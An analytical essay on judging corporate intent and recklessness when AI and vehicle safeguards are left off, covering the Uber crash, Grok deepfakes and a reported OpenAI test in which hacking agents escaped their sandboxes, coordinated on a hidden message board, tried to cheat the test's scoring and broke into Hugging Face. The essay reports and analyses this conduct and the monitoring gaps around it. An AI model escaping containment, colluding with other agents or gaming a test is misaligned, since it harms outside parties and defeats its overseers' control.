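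Intent is harder to judge when motives are mixed. If the early launch is worth $900,000 and the images are worth $2 million, either reason alone would lead the managers to leave the filter off. They would still leave it off if the images were fixed in place, so the simple test implies that they did not intend the images, which can't be right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a man plants a bomb to kill two people and would have planted it to kill either one. They look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed, leaves the person with no reason to act. For the image company, that set contains both the early launch and the images, so the managers intended both. A company therefore can't clear itself just by showing that it also had a sufficient innocent reason.

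Whether a harm counts as intended can depend on how the analyst describes the case. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intended the man's death if the analyst treats the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if the analyst treats them as separate. The image company could similarly claim that it wanted users to get their pictures and pay for them, not to humiliate the people shown. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it reasonable to treat two events as one if the person could not even imagine the first without the second, and it is hard to imagine a fake sexual image of a real woman that does not wrong her.

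Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention. They take how much more likely the action made the harm than an alternative would have, then apply a discount for the alternative's extra cost:

blameworthiness = (increase in probability) × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

The analyst chooses N, and a larger N makes cost matter less. For a woman named in a single request, leaving the filter off raised the chance of a sexual image from 4% to 40%, an increase of 0.36. If the delay and the wrong refusals would have cost the company $990,000, the company's blameworthiness is about 0.32 when N is $10 million and below 0.04 when N is $1.1 million. The formula does not determine which N to use, so the analyst still has to make most of the moral argument.

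Blame depends just as much on which outcome is being judged. With enough users, somebody will end up in a sexual image even with the filter on, so the company bears almost no blame for the fact that it happened to someone, but much more for what happened to a particular victim.

The analyst can also use the probabilities a person should have had in mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor too lazy to read a warning about a drug. A manager who never opened the test results would be in the same position.

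*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts definitions from criminal law to software that makes its own decisions. To intend a result directly, an agent must have had a choice, been able to observe the result, foreseen that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. But the aim can be "implicit", which requires only that the agent could have done something else that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

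By that definition, the image company directly intended the images even if its managers hated the idea, because they could have turned the filter on. Ashton replies that courts already reason like this, since they can't look inside anyone's mind. The trial judge in *Moloney*, an English murder case, told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off". If a man aims a loaded gun at someone's head and fires, a jury can infer his intent without a record of his thoughts.

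But the idea of an implicit aim covers far more cases than the gunman's. Someone who drives too fast, knowing that it might kill a pedestrian, could have slowed down, so under this definition the driver directly intends any death that follows, and recklessness nearly disappears as a separate category. This strict definition may be useful for programming a machine to avoid harm, which is one of Ashton's purposes, but it is a bad guide to whether a company's managers wanted something.

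Ashton's definition of oblique intent is more helpful. It covers side effects that are almost certain to follow if the plan succeeds, even if success is unlikely. A man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because they will die if the bomb works. Ashton points out that the man would not intend the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because the deaths are only a side effect. The image company's managers may likewise have doubted that anyone would use their product. If they knew that a popular launch would certainly produce sexual images of real people, they obliquely intended those images.

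Duff would say that managers who launched early and regretted the images did not intend them, and so would Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Ashton could agree with them on all the facts and would still say that the managers intended the images.

### Judging a decision after the harm

People who judge an omission nearly always know that something went wrong. Knowing an outcome leads people to overestimate how likely it was and how easily others could have foreseen it, a mistake psychologists call hindsight bias.

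Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with 76 Stanford undergraduates and a case about a missing safeguard. Each student watched slides and listened to actors for about half an hour. One group heard a planning hearing in which the city of Duluth had to decide whether to pay someone to operate a new drawbridge in winter. An operator could raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to cause a flood. The other students heard a trial with six witnesses who matched those at the hearing. The city had decided against hiring an operator, the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter, and a bakery was suing.

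An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so everyone received the same rule, that the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. In the planning hearing, 24% of the students (6 of 25) wanted to hire one. In the trial, 57.7% (15 of 26) held the city liable for not hiring one.

A third group heard the same trial, but the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, and 56% (14 of 25) still held the city liable.

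The groups were small, and the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the planning group may have been the one in error, since people may underestimate the risk of harms that have not happened yet. But Bigus and Georgiou cite later studies in which people who knew about a bad outcome again rated it as more foreseeable, and the defendant as more negligent, than people who did not know about it.

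Some of the change may be reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticises courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of the earlier risk or of the quality of the decision. Suppose a juror in the Duluth case thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of a flood is 4% or 14%. The average is 9%, so the operator isn't worth hiring. If a flood then happens in the first winter, the juror's average should rise to about 12% by Bayes' rule, because a flood is more probable if the higher figure is right. That new average is over the limit.

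The juror has then learned about the river, but not about what the city knew when it made its decision. The difference is especially important for intent, which depends only on what people believed at the time. If users of the image company's generator make 5,000 sexual images of real people in the first week, that shows demand was high, but not whether the managers expected it.

Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their warning failed because it only asked people to imagine other outcomes. In earlier studies that did reduce the bias, participants had to state reasons why things might have gone differently. They suggest verdict forms that make jurors write down such alternatives. They also discuss holding a trial in two parts, so that jurors judge the decision before they hear about the outcome, though it is hard to hide from a jury that something went wrong. An investigator has more freedom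 to choose what she learns first. She can read the launch documents before the complaints, and write down how many requests for sexual images a sensible manager would have expected before she finds out how many there were.

The size of the harm can also distort a judgment. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments by Kneer and Machery in which people saw more carelessness behind a severe harm than a minor one. People also wanted a harsher penalty for the severe harm, even after allowing for how careless they thought the person had been.

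### Why people call side effects intentional

Another bias concerns the word "intentionally". Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story. In it, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. For half the people, Knobe changed only "harm" to "help".

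The chairman has the same attitude in both stories, but 82% of those who read about harm said that he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said that he had *not* helped it intentionally. A second experiment, with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his soldiers live or die, had a similar result. Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the story involved harm, and 1.4 for praise when it involved help.

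If the image company's managers cared only about launching on time, they are in much the same position as the chairman. Most people would probably say they intentionally let users make sexual images of real people, even though the images were not part of their aim.

Knobe's result has held up unusually well. *Many Labs 2*, a large project that repeated 28 psychology findings, found that the typical effect shrank from 0.60 to 0.15 standard deviations. Knobe's grew from 1.45 to 1.75, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, which also lists a second successful replication. However, Rasouli Manesh's *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a study of 416 Iranian university students, reports a pattern contrary to Knobe's, so the effect may not be universal.

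Some philosophers suspect that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally only because the experiment gives them no other way to blame him. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about him. One was that he harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and deserved blame. Only 20.9% ranked that first, while 52.2% preferred the statement that he harmed it both knowingly and intentionally, and deserved blame. So most people do seem to think the harm was intentional.

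They may not be making a mistake. Years before the experiment, Duff had argued that people bring about a side effect "intentionally", without intending it, if it gave them a reason not to act and they acted anyway. Of the two side effects, only harm to the environment is a reason not to start a programme, so on Duff's account the majority gave the right answer both times. It would be a mistake, though, to go on to conclude that a company that "intentionally" caused harm was aiming to cause it.

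The effect persisted even when people had another way to express blame, so it is safer to avoid the word. An investigator can ask separately whether the managers wanted the images, whether they knew the images would follow, and whether they saw a serious risk. She can also swap the harm for a benefit, as Knobe did. Suppose leaving the filter off had also made the generator more useful to medical illustrators, and the managers had known this and not cared. If she would not say they meant to help the illustrators, she has no better grounds for saying they meant to hurt the people in the images.

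A company's reputation can have a similar influence. In *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, Strohmaier and Kneer report five experiments with 1,446 participants in total. People thought company directors of bad character had caused a harmful side effect more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than directors of good character. Legal professionals did the same. The severity of the harm had little consistent effect, contrary to what Kneer and Machery found.

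A company that has encouraged abuse before deserves a higher prior. But an investigator who has already raised the prior should not also read each new email in the worst possible light, because that counts the company's reputation repeatedly. To guard against this, she can ask a colleague who doesn't know which company it is to estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

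## Safeguards that are off by default or removed for testing

An investigator can learn more from a safeguard that shipped switched off than from one that was never built, because somebody must have noticed the risk, paid engineers to reduce it and checked that the result worked. But the switch also lets the developer excuse itself by saying that it left the decision to its customers, who know their own users better.

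Whether that excuse is any good depends on who controls the filter. If the image company sells to schools, a head teacher can turn the filter on for every pupil. If the company sells directly to the public, the person typing the request decides whether to use the filter. Nobody who wants a fake nude of a colleague will turn on a filter to stop himself, and the colleague gets no say, so leaving the choice to the user protects the colleague no better than having no filter.

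Even a head teacher can only choose if she knows there is a choice. A notice at sign-up saying that the system complies with 40% of test requests for sexual images of real people would tell her what she needs to know, but a setting called "enhanced controls" four menus down would not. It also matters how hard the filter is to turn on, since ticking a box is much easier than writing code or paying for a more expensive plan. The company can count how many schools have turned the filter on, and if its managers know that only 2% have, they can no longer say they are relying on schools to do it.

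### How strongly defaults stick

Many people never change a setting. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results, from 73,675 people, that compared asking people to opt in with letting them opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who ended up with it by an average of 27 percentage points.

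Suppose that 70% of the image company's business customers would keep the filter if it came switched on. With an average default effect, only 43% would turn it on themselves if it came switched off. If every customer's users make the same number of requests like the test prompts, the system would comply with about 15% of those requests when the filter is on by default and about 25% when it is off by default. The off default would therefore produce nearly 100 more sexual images per 1,000 requests. Both percentages are probably too low, because the customers who go without the filter may have the users who most want such images.

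The results also varied widely around the average. The default had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 results, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. The search for studies ended in May 2017, so it included none on today's chatbots or image generators. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites two famous examples with larger effects. In an organ-donation study, 82% of people chose to donate when that was the default and 42% when it was not. In another study, 86% of new employees joined a pension plan when they were enrolled by default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But White adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

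The organ-donation study also included people who had to choose without a default, and 79% of them chose to donate. A developer that wants its customers to decide can likewise make them choose whether a safeguard is on or off before the product will run.

Defaults have more influence when people take them as recommendations, according to Jachimowicz and colleagues. A head teacher may assume that the company would have turned the filter on if pupils needed it. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that people who set defaults often misjudge how much difference the defaults make. The image company's managers may therefore have sincerely expected most schools to turn the filter on, but they can't use that excuse once they have seen their own usage figures.

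### Google's adjustable filters

Businesses that build products on Google's Gemini models can adjust filters in five categories, including harassment and sexually explicit content. According to Google's *Safety settings*, these filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default for the company's business platform. An earlier page from Google says that the filters used to block anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe by default.

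Google justifies turning the filters off by citing the model's "inherent safety", and says the model's ordinary behaviour is suitable for most uses. It is claiming, in effect, that one protection has replaced another. An investigator could test this by sending the same harmful prompts to an older model with its filters on and a newer model with its filters off. If the newer model did no worse, it would be misleading to say that Google had removed a protection. The image company can't make this argument, because its own tests show how much its model depends on the filter.

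Google doesn't let customers switch off every safeguard. *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that Google's built-in protections always cover. This division is reasonable because a studio writing a violent video game has a good reason to loosen the filter on dangerous content, but no customer has a good reason to allow child exploitation.

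Google also tells customers what the default is, and they can turn on a filter with a slider or a few lines of code. But Google advises them to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. It gave nearly the same advice when the filters were on by default, so a customer who always followed it would have had the filters then but not now.

Safeguards that customers can't switch off can also block legitimate work. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, was investigating an attack on its systems. TechCentral.ie reports that the company couldn't use American commercial models because the work involved giving them large volumes of real attack commands. One solution is to keep the safeguard on and let customers with a good reason apply for an exception. OpenAI has a "trusted access" programme for security teams, which it opened to Hugging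 Face after the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

That solution isn't available for a model that people download. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but each user decides whether to run it, so the filter is in effect off by default. An investigator should then ask why the developer released the model in that form, because no later setting could have protected anyone from a user who didn't want the filter.

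### The Uber test car

Developers also switch off safeguards during testing. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, Uber said at the time that emergency braking was off under computer control to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two omissions with different reasons. Volvo's automatic braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes could not prioritize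 commands from two systems. Uber's own software could brake hard, but only after a one-second delay once it detected an emergency. If it could no longer prevent a crash by then, it slowed the car only gradually. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It identified an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then waited for one second.

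Both of Uber's reasons are believable, and neither suggests that anyone there wanted a crash. It is more useful to examine Uber's substitute for the automatic braking, which was one person in the driver's seat assigned to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to supervise its operators, even though the company had the tools to do so. It also concluded that Uber had switched off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities".

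Those capabilities could have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how she walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The real car hit her at about 39 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre tested the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

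After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar and left Volvo's braking on. So the conflict between the two systems was real but solvable. This doesn't prove that Uber's engineers knew of the solution before the crash, so an investigator would want to find out whether anyone had looked for one.

Prosecutors in the county where Herzberg died had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. Its chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so her letter doesn't show whether she thought switching off the braking was reasonable or just that she couldn't prove a crime. The operator, whom Uber had relied on in place of the automatic braking, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by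 a fully autonomous car* (2023).

### California v. OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well these agents could break into software. They were working on isolated virtual computers and should not have been able to reach the internet or one another. Some found ways to do both, and over about two and a half days they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

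On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" when it trains and experiments with models. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, so he doesn't have to prove that OpenAI wanted the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

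OpenAI has already more or less accepted the word "deliberately", since it wrote in July that its usual safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" for this test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying Bonta seemed to be singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. The real dispute is whether OpenAI had a good reason to switch the safeguards off and whether it put enough in their place.

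OpenAI had a good reason for switching some safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack anything, testers learn how well its refusals work, but not what it could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model will need when it is released. The image company's engineers also had to run their system without the filter to get the 40% figure. That test wouldn't be reckless if the pictures never left the lab.

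However, this reason covers only safeguards that would have spoiled the measurement. The table compares the protections that OpenAI describes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Protection | During the test | Would it have spoiled the measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters against hacking | Reduced or off | Yes, because the model might decline the task |
| Instructions and automatic review that discourage misbehaviour | Off | Not necessarily, if they still allowed the assigned hacking |
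| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Off | No, if it only alerted staff |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but the agents got around it | No |

OpenAI has a fair defence of the isolation, because it had tested the virtual computers and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The missing monitoring is harder to defend, because OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but didn't monitor a test of hacking ability. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it says it used hindsight to improve that monitoring during the investigation, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

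OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. As with Uber's radar, these changes show that better protection was feasible, but they don't show that anyone had considered and rejected it before the attack.

There had been warnings, though. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders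 who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. If so, the company had the same problem as the Bank of New England, where different employees knew different parts of what had happened.

Bonta writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warnings. Ignoring them would suggest recklessness, but missing them might only be negligent. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the suit as one about deception and recklessness, so "ignored" probably matters more to Bonta's case than "missed".

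He also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI's published version says that one of its own alerts led it to investigate on 19 July, and that it made the connection with Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. In both versions OpenAI found out late, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

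An independent investigation has explained a good deal about the agents but much less about the safeguards. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report points out every removal that was important to its conclusions.

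The investigators could not say whether the replacement protections were adequate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards as out of scope. METR's findings therefore cannot prove that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable or that they were reckless.

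The findings are relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A developer might have predicted that very persistent agents would do something unwelcome when they had no legitimate way to succeed. But a task that no model has solved may just be difficult, and OpenAI reports that it found this pattern during its investigation.

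Bonta also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. When OpenAI learned of the incidents matters more than how many there were. If it knew about dozens of them before July, it would struggle to argue that the attack was a surprise, but if it discovered most of them when it searched its records afterwards, they are poor evidence of what it knew when it started the test.

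None of this suggests that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. By Duff's test of failure, the attack was not part of its plan, because OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could hack their assigned targets, and many agents were trying to cheat instead. Whether OpenAI was reckless or negligent depends largely on what the staff on call understood on 27 June, and on whether anyone had decided to run the test without the monitor.

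## Product names, modes and advertising as evidence

A company selling a product, unlike OpenAI with its hacking test, has to tell people what the product is for. Its advertising can therefore show which customers it was looking for and what it hoped they would do with the product, which a missing safeguard can't show. In the earlier calculation, an advertisement promoting sexual images of real people raised the probability that the image company wanted the abuse from 8% to 54%.

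Few companies advertise so plainly. An investigator usually has a slogan, a product name or a post by the chief executive, and has to work out how much it proves.

### How to read an advertisement

It helps to begin with who saw the message. "Create anyone you can imagine" means one thing in a magazine for illustrators and another on a forum where men swap fake nudes of their colleagues. Where a company paid to appear can reveal more than its wording. If the image company bought search advertisements against the phrase "undress my classmate", it was looking for the people who type that. (Advertising software often picks search phrases by itself, so an investigator should check that a person chose this one.)

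The uses a company promotes in sample pictures, tutorials and suggested prompts are good evidence of what it intended, because someone chose them from everything the product can do. Advertising may name a harmful use, as in "See your ex naked", or only imply it, as in "No limits". Readers have to guess what the second phrase covers, and an accuser will tend to assume the worst.

It also matters who approved the message. A post by the chief executive is much better evidence of the company's aims than a freelance copywriter's line that no manager read. If managers kept the line after complaints, they adopted it.

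The last question is whether the message would appeal equally to lawful customers. The Supreme Court resolved this question in the gunmakers' favor when it said that their pistols might appeal to millions of law-abiding buyers. One way to answer it for the image company is to imagine that its filter worked perfectly, so that nobody could make a sexual image of a real person. Customers who came for "posters in seconds" would still get what they wanted, but customers who came for "undress anyone" would not.

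### Laws that read purpose from promotion

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation and the "promotional or sales materials and statements". A provider that advertises a use therefore can't show that the use was unintended just by forbidding it in the terms of service. Under the EU's ban on intimate-image tools, an advertisement could help show that a system was intended for making such images.

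This "intended purpose" is different from purpose as a state of mind. If managers hoped for sexual images but never said so, the documents considered under the Act would not show it. But if marketing staff promoted such images without telling the managers, the company could still have that intended purpose.

American drug and device law has worked this way for much longer. In 1969 a federal appeals court in New York held that a wrinkle lotion called Sudden Change was legally a drug. It was mostly water with some cattle protein, but the seller advertised it as a "face lift without surgery". Under the current rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 801.4, an official can infer the seller's "objective intent" from the seller's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which it is distributed.

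An older version of the rule said that a manufacturer who knew of another use had to supply labelling for it. Manufacturers worried that knowing how doctors used a product could make that use an intended one. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration changed the wording so that a firm no longer counts as intending an unapproved use of an approved device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. The agency made a matching change for drugs.

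The protection is narrow, because officials can still weigh the firm's knowledge alongside other evidence, much as *Grokster* let courts weigh a missing filter. It also relies on a doctor acting as an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient, and nobody with that training or duty does the same between the image company and the woman in the picture.

### Grok's "spicy" mode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it promised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", according to Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman whose picture Grok had altered. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. Berger Montague allege that an employee boasted the mode "can do nudity", and that xAI advertised the mode as a benefit of subscriptions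 costing $30 or $300 a month.

So xAI plainly wanted to sell sexual content. But sexual pictures of invented adults are generally lawful in the United States, and plenty of people want them. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a post from 14 January 2026 in which Musk wrote that Grok should allow partial nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". The spicy mode could still have offered such pictures if a filter had protected every real person. The name "spicy" alone is therefore weak evidence that xAI wanted anyone to be undressed without consent.

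But Musk wrote that post after the scandal, and the product had not matched it. According to Berger Montague, a reporter who tried the mode in August 2025 asked for pictures of Taylor Swift, without requesting nudity, and got topless videos. After that story was published, xAI could hardly claim not to know that the mode worked on real people. Users could also start from an existing photograph. The lawful customers for that feature are people editing pictures of themselves or a willing partner, a much smaller market than the one for invented adults.

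Berger Montague read too much into another piece of evidence, Grok's published instructions. These imposed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless other instructions did, and Berger Montague conclude that xAI "expressly programmed" Grok to produce whatever sexual content users requested, including deepfakes. The passage they quote doesn't mention real people. It is better evidence that a rule was missing, and that the omission was selective, since xAI did have a written instruction against child sexual abuse material.

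Selling lawful sexual content also makes the unlawful kind harder to stop. A company that bans all nudity can block anything that looks like it, whereas xAI had to tell an invented adult from a real one. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Business Insider that a developer without a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Because xAI chose that market, its critics can fairly ask what it did to prepare for the harder filtering.

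Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator estimated that Grok had complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone since the spring of 2025. The estimate is one person's recollection, and Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. If it is roughly right, Grok did far worse than the image company's unfiltered system, and people at xAI had months to notice.

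### The bikini pictures

On 24 December 2025 xAI opened Grok's picture editor to everyone on X. A user could tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. A week later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that he had asked Grok to put his head on someone else's bikini picture and called the result "perfect".

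Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, more than fourteen times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. The editor had already been open to everyone for seven of those earlier nine days, so its release doesn't explain the jump by itself. But users had started the bikini trend before Musk joined in, and it might have spread without him.

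Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated a total of three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate of 23,000 is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group counted swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news notes that it did not assess whether the people shown had consented. An unknown number of the three million images were therefore harmless.

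Musk's post is stronger evidence than the name of the mode because it reached a huge general audience, came from the top of the company, and showed a specific use, which was putting a real person in a bikini. But that person was Musk, who had agreed to it. The harmful version was only implied, and a filter that protected everyone who had not consented would still have allowed his joke. The post suggests that he was careless about what users would do next, but it doesn't show that he wanted them to undress strangers.

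The company's conduct over the following days is more informative. On 1 January a user complained that releasing the feature without stopping it from working on children was "wildly irresponsible", and an xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tighter guardrails, according to KEYT. Two days later Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. He was also celebrating Grok's rise in the app store rankings, Siddiqui and colleagues report. He could have been pleased with the extra traffic without ever having planned the abuse, but by then he must have known about it.

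On 8 January X limited image generation to paying users. Everyone else got a message from Grok that they could "subscribe to unlock these features". Berger Montague describe this as charging for abuse that had been free. The limit may instead have been meant to deter abuse, since people who have handed over payment details may think twice, and the number of images did fall sharply. The following week X blocked Grok's account on X from putting real people in revealing clothing, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make such pictures in the Grok app.

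That last gap is hard to excuse, because xAI had shown that it could block these edits in one place, knew what happened without the block, and left the app open to the same use. The gap is much stronger support than the word "spicy" for an accusation that the company accepted the abuse.

SpaceX later described the "spicy" mode differently to investors, warning them in May 2026 that such features could bring regulatory scrutiny, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The warning would have been strong evidence that SpaceX was aware of the risk if it had come a year earlier.

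### The lawsuits and the companies' defence

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and related companies over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first cases brought by US states over the images. Virginia says the companies marketed "a 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity" and that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

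"Feature" is ambiguous here. The marketing is good evidence that xAI saw permissiveness about nudity as a selling point, but much weaker evidence that it saw undressing unwilling people as one. Virginia's wording lets a reader confuse the two claims.

The states don't have to prove either. They are suing under consumer protection laws and mainly accuse the companies of misleading people about safety. This is compatible with the accusation about marketing because the two messages had different audiences. The spicy mode was for people who wanted to make pictures, and a customer attracted by weak safeguards can't also have been deceived into expecting strong ones. But the assurances about safety also reached people who had posted family photographs on X, and they could have been misled.

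According to Popular AI, the penalties can reach $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Under Oregon's statute, a violation is wilful even if the company only should have known that it was breaking the law. A finding of "wilful" deception in Oregon could therefore mean only negligence, and it would concern what the company told consumers, not whether it wanted the images.

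SpaceX's AI division responded the same day. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes it as saying that people made this material by deliberately breaking its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that it had promptly tightened protections after the misuse early in the year and now screens every prompt and output.

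xAI had made the same argument in July, when it sued a user, Terry Harwood, in Texas. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, it accuses him of generating child sexual abuse material with prompts designed to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent ban. It also wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims, Techdirt reports. Its complaint points out that its terms forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and says that it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to a child-protection centre in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests.

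Those figures are real evidence against the idea that xAI welcomed child abuse. Oregon anticipates this argument, saying that fewer than one in ten of xAI's earlier reports initially gave investigators enough information to act on, according to Silverman. The terms of service are weaker evidence, because few users read them and millions saw the picture of Musk in a bikini.

An investigator can test the claim about circumvention by looking at the prompts. Someone who needs forty attempts and a coded vocabulary is circumventing a safeguard, but the plaintiffs in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* say users were typing "Remove her clothes," which is not circumvention. It is also implausible that users circumvented the safeguards 1.8 million times in nine days. The company could answer that its statement was about explicit images and that most of the 1.8 million were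 bikini pictures. A court would need the prompts behind the explicit images to judge that answer.

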